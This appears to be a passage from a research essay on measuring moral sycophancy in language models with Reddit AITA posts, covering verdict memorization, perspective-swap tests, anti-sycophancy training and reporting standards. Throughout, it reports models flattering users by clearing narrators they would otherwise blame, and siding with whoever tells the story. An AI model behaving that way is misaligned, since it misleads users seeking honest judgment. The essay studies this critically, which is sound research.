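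Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, show that models withhold judgments they would give in another setting. They took 200 posts from the same AITA collections and asked seven models to evaluate "the narrator's actions", using five versions of the request. They treated each model's most common verdict on a post as its independent judgment. They then sent each post as an ordinary user message with no added instructions.

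Claude Sonnet 4.5 had found the narrator at fault in 94% of the posts, but 27.7% of those judgments changed to NTA when the narrator was the user. For Llama 3.3 70B, 46.3% of at-fault judgments changed to NTA. Changes in the other direction were rare (4.0% of NTA judgments for Llama and none for Claude), so random variation can't explain the result.

The experiment changed two things at once. The first prompt presented the narrator as someone else and also asked for an evaluation. The request for an evaluation may matter more. In the study by Isley and colleagues, newer models assigned about as much fault in the first person as in the third. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that models blamed posters far less when nobody asked for a verdict.

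Neither result shows where the withheld judgments came from. A model could have recalled that the crowd blamed the narrator or worked out that the narrator behaved badly. A model that had learned the forum's norms should also match the crowd more often than these models do, so suppression may hide norm learning as well as recall.

The first version of *ELEPHANT* contains an indirect test of this explanation. It added a request for "direct advice, even if critical" to the prompt. If this had released stored verdicts, blame should have increased on YTA posts but not on NTA posts. For the six models with published results, blame increased by an average of 22 points on YTA posts and 23 points on NTA posts. Most of these models became harsher on both types of post. GPT-4o came closest to the expected pattern, with increases of 11 points on YTA posts and 5 on NTA posts, and its accuracy rose to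 75%. However, better judgment under a more demanding prompt would produce the same pattern.

Asking the model what Reddit decided would be a stronger test, because it removes the reason to be kind. The researcher would ask for both Reddit's verdict and the model's own opinion, on old posts and on posts from after the training cut-off. Suppose that, on YTA posts, the model's own opinion matches the crowd on 48% of old posts and 46% of new ones, but it correctly reports Reddit's verdict on 80% of old posts and 65% of new ones. The 65% comes from knowing the forum's habits or judging the case well. If the old and new posts are equally difficult, the model recalls the verdict on about 43% of the old posts (0.15 / 0.35) but rarely uses it when giving an opinion. The test should include NTA posts as well, since a model might predict a harsh verdict from Reddit whatever the post says.

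With open models, researchers can also give the same posts to a base model, which has finished pretraining but not post-training, and to the chat model built from it, which shares its pretraining data. If the base model predicts the crowd's verdict much better on old posts than on new ones, and the chat model shows no such gap, post-training has probably suppressed recall. The test needs new posts as well as old ones because a base model may be better than the chat model at imitating the forum in general.

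### The same conflict from the other side

The final version of *ELEPHANT* tests whether models blame the same person whoever tells the story, using 1,591 conflicts. The researchers sampled 2,000 NTA posts and had GPT-4o select those in which the other person was clearly in the wrong. GPT-4o then rewrote each story from that person's point of view. A model that remembered whom the crowd blamed, or that judged consistently, would answer NTA to the original and YTA to the retelling.

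Eleven models answered NTA to both versions in an average of 48% of pairs. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5 and 40% for GPT-4o. The other seven ranged from 49% to 68%. In one pair, a daughter refused to help her mother, who had said the daughter was too young to know anything. GPT-4o cleared the daughter in the original and the mother in the retelling, while Gemini blamed the mother both times.

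This is good evidence that many models don't rely on a memory of who was at fault, but weaker evidence that they don't recall the label itself. Every original has an NTA verdict, so a model that recognized the conflict and repeated the memorized label would also answer NTA twice. Retelling YTA posts from the other side would distinguish repeating the label from siding with the narrator, because a model would answer YTA twice in the first case and NTA twice in the second.

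GPT-4o's results allow a rough comparison between old posts and stories that no crowd had judged. In the balanced test, it blamed only 5% of NTA posters. If it blamed the same share in the originals here, it cleared between 40% and 45% of the wrongdoers in the retellings, compared with 52% of the posters in real YTA threads. A public verdict on the exact text apparently did not help it much. But GPT-4o also selected the clearest conflicts and wrote the retellings, which may have made them easier for it to judge.

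The quality of the retellings is a bigger problem. In a five-week student project, *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, Wang (2026) found that 52% of the retellings had lost important details. Using only the faithful retellings reduced the measured rate of double clearing by 13 percentage points, though it remained substantial. DeepSeek R1, which reasons before it answers, cleared both sides in 49% of pairs, compared with 66% for DeepSeek V3.

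Some retellings also change the question. One original post asks whether an aunt was wrong not to give her niece money for graduation. The retelling asks whether the niece was wrong to feel "disappointed and undervalued" after her visit. A model can consistently clear both, because the aunt owed no money and the niece can't be blamed for a feeling. The published instructions told GPT-4o to turn "Am I the asshole" into "Is this person the asshole for doing this to me?" If a retelling ends with that question, a verdict of NTA ("not the asshole") may clear the original poster again.

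Telling both versions in the third person made little difference. GPT-4o's rate fell from 40% to 35%, while Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 67% to 68%. Sycophancy should have weakened once the narrator was no longer the user. These models may instead favor whichever side's account they are given, or default to NTA.

### How recall distorts a sycophancy score

Researchers use old YTA posts to measure how often a model wrongly affirms its user. If the model recalls some of those verdicts and gives them, it will look less sycophantic than it is with new conflicts. Let $s$ be the measured rate of clearing YTA posters and $r$ the share of posts on which the model gives a recalled YTA verdict. The rate without recall is then

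$$s_0 = \frac{s}{1 - r}$$

With $s$ = 0.51 and $r$ = 0.20, $s_0$ is about 0.64. This higher rate would apply when a person brings the model a new quarrel, because the model has no memorized verdict on it.

Recall can also raise the sycophancy score, because a model that learned a dissenting NTA comment from a YTA thread will appear to flatter the poster. In the retelling test, remembering who was at fault lowers the score, while repeating the NTA label raises it. Recall can therefore bias the score in either direction, depending on the test and what the model memorized.

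These errors could distort comparisons between models. Gemini 1.5 Flash cleared only 18% of YTA posters in the balanced test, the lowest rate of the eight models, but this was due more to harshness than to memory. Although Google had licensed Reddit's content before the model came out, recalling the crowd's verdicts should have reduced both kinds of error, and Gemini also blamed 47% of NTA posters, more than any other model.

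Li, Menon and colleagues raise a related objection to measuring sycophancy against human answers. A model may disagree with the crowd because of different standards rather than sycophancy. Comparing a model's answers in two settings avoids this problem. It also reduces the effect of recall, provided the model is equally likely to recall the verdict in both settings.

### Crowd verdicts as training targets

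Developers who want less flattering models may train them on the crowd's verdicts. Any later agreement with those verdicts would partly result from that training, so evaluators would need a held-out set to show that the model had learned something more general.

*Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the crowd's verdicts for evaluation but not for training. For each post, the model lists the people the conflict affects, selects three of them and writes ten possible replies. A frozen copy of the model then simulates whether the user and each of the three people would accept each reply. Training favors replies that everyone accepts over replies that someone vetoes.

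The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and three other open models on 1,000 AITA posts and tested them on another 1,000. After training, the models cleared an average of 34.1% of YTA posters, down from 75.0%. But Qwen3-8B, the paper's main example, also blamed more NTA posters. Separate versions of the models, trained on conflicts told from both sides, cleared both narrators in an average of 26.6% of test pairs, down from 62.9%. The Qwen3-8B version blamed both narrators about as often as it cleared both.

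All of these posts came from existing benchmarks, and the paper describes no split by date. The test posts were new to the additional training, but they could have been in the models' pretraining data. That doesn't undermine the before-and-after comparison, because both versions of each model had the same pretraining and neither received any verdicts afterwards. Still, some of the improvement could have come from the training making the models more likely to give verdicts they had already memorized. For Qwen3-8B, the increase in false blame suggests that at least part of the improvement was a general shift towards criticism.

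An experiment in the paper's appendix shows how training on human answers can fail. The researchers took general advice questions, each with one human reply, and trained Qwen3-8B to prefer answers that took the same side as that reply. By the third pass, the model ranked essentially all the training pairs correctly. But on new questions, it endorsed the user in 89% of the answers that took a clear stance, compared with 83% before training and about 50% for people. The model had fitted the training examples without learning when people endorse someone.

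The same method worked on statements of harmful intentions, where the desired answer was always to criticize, and cut endorsement of new statements from 52% to 8%. Giving the same judgment every time is much easier to learn than judging each case separately. Training only on YTA posts could therefore teach a model to blame every poster, and that model would score well on a test set of only YTA posts.

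*ELEPHANT* trained models on preferences derived from human comments, including comments on its YTA posts. It used 80% of the data for training and the rest, including 382 YTA posts, for testing. Before training, Llama 3 8B validated posters 58 percentage points more often than the human commenters did. After training to reduce validation, it validated them 3 points less often than the commenters did. This change carried over to the test posts, but they were as old as the training posts and could also have been in Llama's pretraining data. Another version, trained to reduce several kinds of sycophancy at once, never cleared both narrators in a retold conflict, but this result is misleading because the model failed to answer YTA or NTA to most of the prompts.

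A developer who trains on AITA verdicts needs a stricter split between training and test posts. Reposts and retellings of the same conflict should all go in the same set, and the test posts should be newer than both the pretraining data and the added training data. The test also needs NTA posts, so that a model can't pass by blaming everyone.

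## What agreement with a crowd can show about a model's values

Researchers use agreement with a crowd to support at least four claims about a model. The weakest is that the model can predict what this crowd will decide. A stronger claim is that it shares the crowd's norms and applies them even when nobody asks it to imitate the crowd. The third claim is stronger still: that it will act on those norms in new situations, such as answering a user's email. The strongest is that it judges well.

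A score that comes from recalled verdicts supports none of these claims, because a memorized verdict doesn't help the model judge a post it hasn't seen. The score doesn't refute them either, since the model might have reached the same verdicts without having memorized them.

| Claim | Control for recall | What else the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model can predict this crowd | Posts from after the training cut-off | A score well above that of always giving the commonest verdict |
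| It shares the crowd's norms | New posts, with versions that change a relevant fact | Similar verdicts when the prompt doesn't mention the forum |
| It will act on those norms | New situations in which the model must do something | Observed conduct, when nobody has asked for a moral verdict |
| It judges well | New cases | A standard other than the crowd's opinion |

A model can predict a crowd's verdicts without sharing the crowd's values, just as a lawyer can predict a judge's rulings and think half of them unjust. In the study of posts from 2022 and 2023, the prompt named AITA and defined its labels, so the models may have been predicting the forum's verdicts when they agreed with it.

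There is already evidence against assuming that a model will act on the norms it shares with a crowd. Lazar distinguishes the ability to recognize and understand reasons from the disposition to act on them, and notes that either can exist without the other. Models that blame a narrator when asked for an evaluation often clear the same person when that person is the user. In an experiment described in *Position* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026), Nunes and colleagues gave models one questionnaire about abstract values and another about concrete violations. The answers were consistent within each questionnaire but conflicted between them. According to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, the abstract answers explained at most 10% of the variation in the concrete ones for GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, compared with 17% to 38% for people. Both models are old, but a score from either questionnaire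 alone would not have revealed the conflict.

### Prediction as a goal of its own

Some researchers want a model to predict moral opinion and don't need it to share that opinion. Kierans and colleagues define the task as estimating

$$P(j \mid q, \pi)$$

which is the probability that a member of population $\pi$ gives judgment $j$ on question $q$. They contrast it with producing a judgment and a valid argument for it from the principles of some moral theory. A model can succeed at either task and fail at the other. Two siblings who both care about fairness may still disagree over whether to split an inheritance equally or by need, so knowing that a population cares about fairness doesn't settle what a fair split would be.

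Predicting a crowd's opinion can be useful. Someone about to send an angry message to a sister may want to know how other people would see it, and a forecast that 60% would object is more informative than a single label. Comparing a model with the whole spread of opinion also avoids treating a narrow majority as the truth. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* made this comparison using AITA posts. Skorski and Landowska (2025) took a similar approach in *Beyond Human Judgment*, modeling annotators' disagreements instead of taking the majority label as correct. They used more than 250,000 annotations of the moral values expressed in texts from social networks, news and forums. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick typically ranked among the top quarter of annotators and missed far fewer moral values than people did. This result supports only a modest claim, because noticing that a text is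 about loyalty is much easier than deciding who betrayed whom.

If a model is recalling memorized verdicts, its agreement with the crowd doesn't show that it can predict verdicts on new posts, but testing it on posts written after its training cutoff is enough to solve this. The harder problem is $\pi$, the population whose judgments the model is supposed to predict. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gave models 116 moral vignettes that a nationally representative sample of Americans had already judged. Most models put more weight on care and fairness, relative to authority, loyalty and sanctity, than the sample did. AITA's users lean the same way, according to the VICE survey. A model could therefore match the forum closely and still predict poorly what Americans in general think.

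The same study found that each developer's larger and more capable models were further from the national sample. If models had mainly been recalling published ratings of these vignettes, the larger ones should have been closer to those ratings. Post-training may explain why they were further away, since it can move a model away from the average opinion in its training data.

### Performance and competence

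Haas and colleagues object to inferring moral competence from agreement of any kind. They distinguish it from moral performance, as the philosopher Joshua May, a co-author, explains in UAB Reporter (2026). Moral performance means giving morally appropriate answers, while moral competence means giving them because of the morally relevant considerations. A model may have learned to imitate moral judgment without those considerations playing any part, which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem.

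Their best argument is practical. Nobody can test a system on every patient who might need an organ transplant, so a hospital that wanted to use one would need reason to expect good answers in untested cases. A high test score provides that reason if the model responds to the relevant considerations, but not if it has memorized the answers.

UAB Reporter's further claim that models "have essentially memorized the entire internet" is far too strong, since a model can usually reproduce a text only after training on many copies of it. But the argument doesn't depend on that claim. A model that had memorized no threads could still have a facsimile of moral judgment if it had learned that AITA commenters side with brides against mothers-in-law and applied that pattern regardless of what either had done. Ruling out verdict recall therefore solves only part of the facsimile problem.

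Competence is also easier to test than this distinction may suggest. People can't inspect one another's reasoning directly either, and they judge a colleague's competence by how the colleague handles varied and unfamiliar cases. Performance on old posts is weak evidence of competence. Haas and colleagues propose a much better test, which is whether a model responds soundly to both relevant and irrelevant changes in new cases.

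May doesn't think current systems are competent. Lazar thinks the best ones are probably better at moral reasoning than the median person, and invites doubters to ask a capable model about their own dilemmas. That advice happens to avoid verdict recall, because no crowd has judged a private dilemma. But finding an answer sophisticated doesn't show what the answer depended on.

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) trained six linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to detect values such as care, fairness and loyalty in that activity. The six directions they found overlapped but did not merge into one general "moral" signal (their average cosine similarity was 0.26, where 1 would mean identical). The direction for a dilemma could be partly reconstructed from the directions of the two conflicting values,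 2.7 times as well as from a mismatched pair, but most of it was specific to the conflict. The paper concludes that the model represents the moral tension and "not a pre-resolved judgment". Earlier work reviewed in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* is consistent with this, since it found that probes could detect these values even though nobody had explicitly taught them to the models.

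This is evidence against the view that a model is just a list of verdicts. It doesn't show what produces the answer on a famous thread, because a model could represent a conflict in detail and still output a memorized label. An intervention would be more informative. If suppressing the direction for fairness changed verdicts on new fairness disputes but not on old ones, the old verdicts would probably come from memory.

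### The case against matching verdicts

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, think that researchers should largely stop trying to match verdicts, even on fresh cases. They surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral competence of language models. All but one asked for verdicts, and 52 compared them with a reference answer from crowd workers, experts or some other source. Only 28 checked whether a model was consistent across similar cases or repeated questions. Sixty-six papers used fixed test cases, which Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar note is a contamination risk for newer models.

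Their objection is that reasonable people disagree on most complex moral questions, so there is usually no single correct verdict to match. Taking a vote doesn't create one. Different voting rules can give different winners, as the two accounts of AITA's bot illustrate, and a majority can contradict itself. Suppose a man skips his sister's wedding, and three readers agree that he is at fault only if he had promised to come and had no good excuse:

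| | Did he promise? | Did he lack a good excuse? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | YTA |
| Ben | Yes | No | NTA |
| Carla | No | Yes | NTA |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | NTA |

Most readers think he promised, and most think he had no excuse, but most also answer NTA. A model that accepted the majority's view on both questions and reasoned correctly would contradict the crowd verdict, and an agreement score would count that as an error.

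Snoswell and colleagues would instead ask whether a model is reasonable. A reasonable model's verdicts fall within an acceptable range, it can justify them with adequate reasons, it treats similar cases alike, and its mistakes are understandable. Checking that verdicts fall within the acceptable range doesn't rule out recall, since a memorized crowd verdict will almost always do so. Checking that the model treats similar cases alike is more useful, because a model that has memorized one thread may judge a similar new dispute differently.

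The objection is weaker for one-sided threads. Snoswell and colleagues allow that extreme cases may have a right answer. When 95% of commenters condemn someone who stole a roommate's rent money, few people outside the forum would disagree. Posts with near-unanimous verdicts could therefore serve as a screening test. Failing it would be much more informative than passing, because recall, norm learning and ordinary good sense would all produce a pass, while recall could rarely explain why a model contradicted almost everyone. The test should leave out topics on which the forum's politics make its members more unanimous than the public.

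### Morality learned from other people

People also learn morality from others, partly by hearing their verdicts. If a child's values can come from years of parental praise and blame, a model's values could come from millions of comments. Lazar makes the best case for this reply. He thinks models clearly acquire some deep moral understanding by learning to predict text, and he points out that they somehow learn good moral reasoning from data that also contain a lot of bad reasoning. It isn't obvious that copying alone would have that result.

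Philosophers have debated a similar question about people. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, uses "pure moral testimony" for a moral claim that someone makes without giving reasons, such as a friend's statement that eating animals is wrong. Most people would happily trust the friend on whether animals suffer, but it seems odd to settle the moral question just by taking the friend's word for it. On Hills's account, testimony can pass on moral knowledge but usually not moral understanding, which consists of abilities. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can:

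- follow another person's explanation and explain it in their own words
- reach the conclusion from the reasons, and supply the reasons when given the conclusion
- do the same for cases that are similar but not identical

A model that has only stored "YTA" for the thread about the rent money has one piece of pure testimony and none of these abilities. Similarly, a student who remembers that the answer to question 14 is "wrong" hasn't acquired a value, even if everyone else's values also came from a teacher. A model that has learned the forum's norms can at least judge similar cases, and may be able to explain them. The reply therefore holds for norm learning but not for verdict recall.

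A model might have values and also recall verdicts, but the recalled verdicts would not be evidence of the values. Hills discusses a similar case in a person. Peter, a character invented by the philosopher Karen Jones, is committed to opposing sexism but bad at recognizing it except in blatant cases. Jones thinks Peter should trust the women who tell him that certain men are sexist, even when he can't see why. Opposing sexism is plainly one of Peter's values even though he borrows his verdicts. The evidence for that value is his commitment, which leads him to care about what the women say and presumably to act on it. The borrowed verdicts alone would show only that he had listened to them.

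Robert Howell thinks the trouble with moral testimony is that a belief taken on someone's word may be isolated from the believer's feelings, motives and other beliefs. Hills answers that it need not be, and that a person's own intuitions can be just as isolated. If both are right, we can test a verdict by how it connects with everything else, wherever it came from. A model that answers YTA to the man who left his trash on a branch should also tell a user to take trash home from a park without bins. If it doesn't, the verdict is probably isolated.

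Other philosophers are more accepting of moral deference. Julia Markovits argues that acting on moral testimony can sometimes be morally worthy, and compares it to taking medicine on a doctor's advice. A 2013 blog post, *testimony and moral understanding*, grants that testimony yields knowledge at best, but denies that this makes it bad to rely on a trustworthy source. These defenses apply only when the source is reliable, and AITA's verdict may be the opinion of whoever commented first. Paulina Sliwa's *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* rejects Hills's list of abilities as too narrow and identifies moral understanding with the ability to know right from wrong. On that view, correct verdicts on new cases would be better evidence of understanding than Hills allows. Recalling a stored verdict would still be weak evidence, because it doesn't require a general ability to tell right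 from wrong.

AITA comments usually explain their verdicts, so they offer more than pure testimony. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can be a source of understanding when it is cooperative and the listener doesn't merely defer. We don't know whether anything similar happens in training, but the data are at least suitable. For example, Dolma's length limit excludes short comments, so its AITA data contain far more arguments than bare labels.

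### Scoring reasons instead of verdicts

If understanding shows in explanations, researchers could score a model's reasons and ignore its verdict. Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *MOREBENCH*, did this with 1,000 dilemmas. They recruited 53 people with expertise in moral philosophy, who wrote at least 20 criteria for each dilemma, such as a consideration that a good analysis should mention. A second expert reviewed each list. Every criterion has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important), and another language model decides which ones an answer meets. In effect, the score is the share of the total weight that the answer gets right:

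$$s = \frac{\sum_j |w_j|\, c_j}{\sum_j |w_j|}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets a positive criterion or avoids a negative one, and 0 otherwise. With weights of +3, +2 and −3, an answer that meets the first criterion, misses the second and avoids the third scores 6/8, or 75%.

This method gives no direct credit for a memorized verdict. To check this, Chiu and colleagues had experts write high-quality analyses that argued for opposite conclusions in 30 cases. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that was not statistically significant.

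However, a model can memorize reasons too. The top comment on a famous thread usually explains the verdict, and hundreds of other comments repeat or extend the explanation. Chiu and colleagues keep half of their dilemmas private to limit contamination. This protects the criteria but may not protect the stories, because most of the everyday ones come from DailyDilemmas, a public dataset that Snoswell and colleagues list among those drawn from online forums. A model could recall a discussion of a similar quarrel even if it had never seen the criteria.

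The results don't look like simple recall. Larger models remember more, but the largest model didn't score highest in any of the five families with more than one size. Recall should also help more with listing considerations than with weighing them. But the difference was small: the models' reasoning traces met 53% of the criteria for identifying considerations and 48% of those for integrating them. The size comparison is weak evidence, though, because smaller models wrote longer traces, which had more chances to meet a criterion.

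Zhu and Lazar judged 44% of the criteria too specific by the benchmark's own rules and had language models rewrite them in more general terms. The average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3, and every model gained between 17 and 21 points. This is a good reason not to read the original scores as proof of poor moral reasoning. But general criteria are easier to meet with stock phrases about honesty, autonomy and the other person's feelings. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, met 4,013 of the 4,581 rewritten positive criteria, so the revised test may not distinguish careful analysis from a fluent list of such phrases.

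Neither version shows whether a model's reasons produced its verdict, and Zhu and Lazar say their results leave this open. None of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed tested it. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) raises the possibility that moral explanations are a learned style. It sorted models' explanations by stage of moral development and found very little variation across model sizes, designs and prompting strategies. Either a shared style or a shared ability would explain that uniformity.

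Researchers could test whether a model's verdict depends on the reason it gives by removing that reason from the post. If the model blames a husband "because you hid the loan from your wife", they would edit the post so that he had told her, and ask again. The model may still be right to blame him if he did something else wrong, so the test needs new posts for comparison. Suppose the verdict stays the same after the edit on 50% of old posts and 30% of equally difficult new ones. By the same formula as before, the model would be relying on a recalled verdict for about 29% of the old posts (0.20 / 0.70) and making up a reason for it.

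Scoring a model's reasons is still worth doing even though it avoids only one form of recall and is exposed to another, partly because it can reveal weaknesses that a verdict alone doesn't show. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, did much worse at identifying the morally relevant features when Kilov and colleagues moved from published vignettes to new ones.

### How one developer uses crowd-judged posts

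In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, Google DeepMind researchers De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tried to improve the moral judgment of a small Gemma 4 model by rewarding good arguments, and used AITA material as an outside check on the method. For training, they took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and had the model write eight answers to each prompt. The model then compared its answers in pairs, and training reinforced the ones it preferred.

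The trained model was more decisive on ambiguous dilemmas from another benchmark, where reversing the order of the options changed 6.6% of its verdicts, down from 14.3%. On *ELEPHANT*, however, it sided with the narrator from both perspectives almost as often (44.0%, down from 45.3%). It also became more willing to accept the user's framing of a problem, and its accuracy at finding the moral of a fable fell by three points. Consistency, which Snoswell and colleagues recommend measuring, can evidently improve when judgment does not.

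A before-and-after comparison is a sensible use of crowd-judged posts, because recall should largely cancel out. Recall doesn't cancel out of the 44.0% rate itself, which also depends heavily on the prompt. Four carefully chosen examples reduced the rate to 26.8% without any training, while random examples raised it to 48.8%.

A developer could go further than outside researchers by searching its own pretraining and post-training data for the test posts and publishing separate scores for the posts it finds and those it doesn't.

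### A reporting standard

Each item below prevents a particular mistake in reading an agreement score.

| What to report | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| The claim that the score is meant to support | Presenting a prediction of the crowd as evidence of good judgment |
| The forum, the dates of the posts, the rule that fixed each verdict and how divided the commenters were | Treating one community's opinion, or one commenter's, as "human values" |
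| Agreement on YTA and NTA posts separately, with a chance-corrected score | Rewarding a model that clears or blames almost everyone |
| The exact model version, its pretraining and post-training cut-offs, and any search tools | Calling posts new when the model trained on them or could look them up |
| Separate scores for comparable posts from before and after the cut-off, with confidence intervals | Counting recalled verdicts as judgment |
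| Results for reworded posts and for posts with a changed fact, in both age groups, with a noise floor | Mistaking random variation or careless reading for recall |
| The full prompt, including whether it names the forum and whether it asks for a verdict or for advice | Mistaking imitation of the forum, or politeness to the user, for the model's own standards |
| Whether the verdict changes when the reason given for it no longer applies | Crediting a justification that played no part in the verdict |

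Most of these items require only disclosure or a different breakdown of the results. A study that can add only one experiment should test the model on posts from after its training cut-off, because without them even the claim that the model can predict the crowd is not securely supported.
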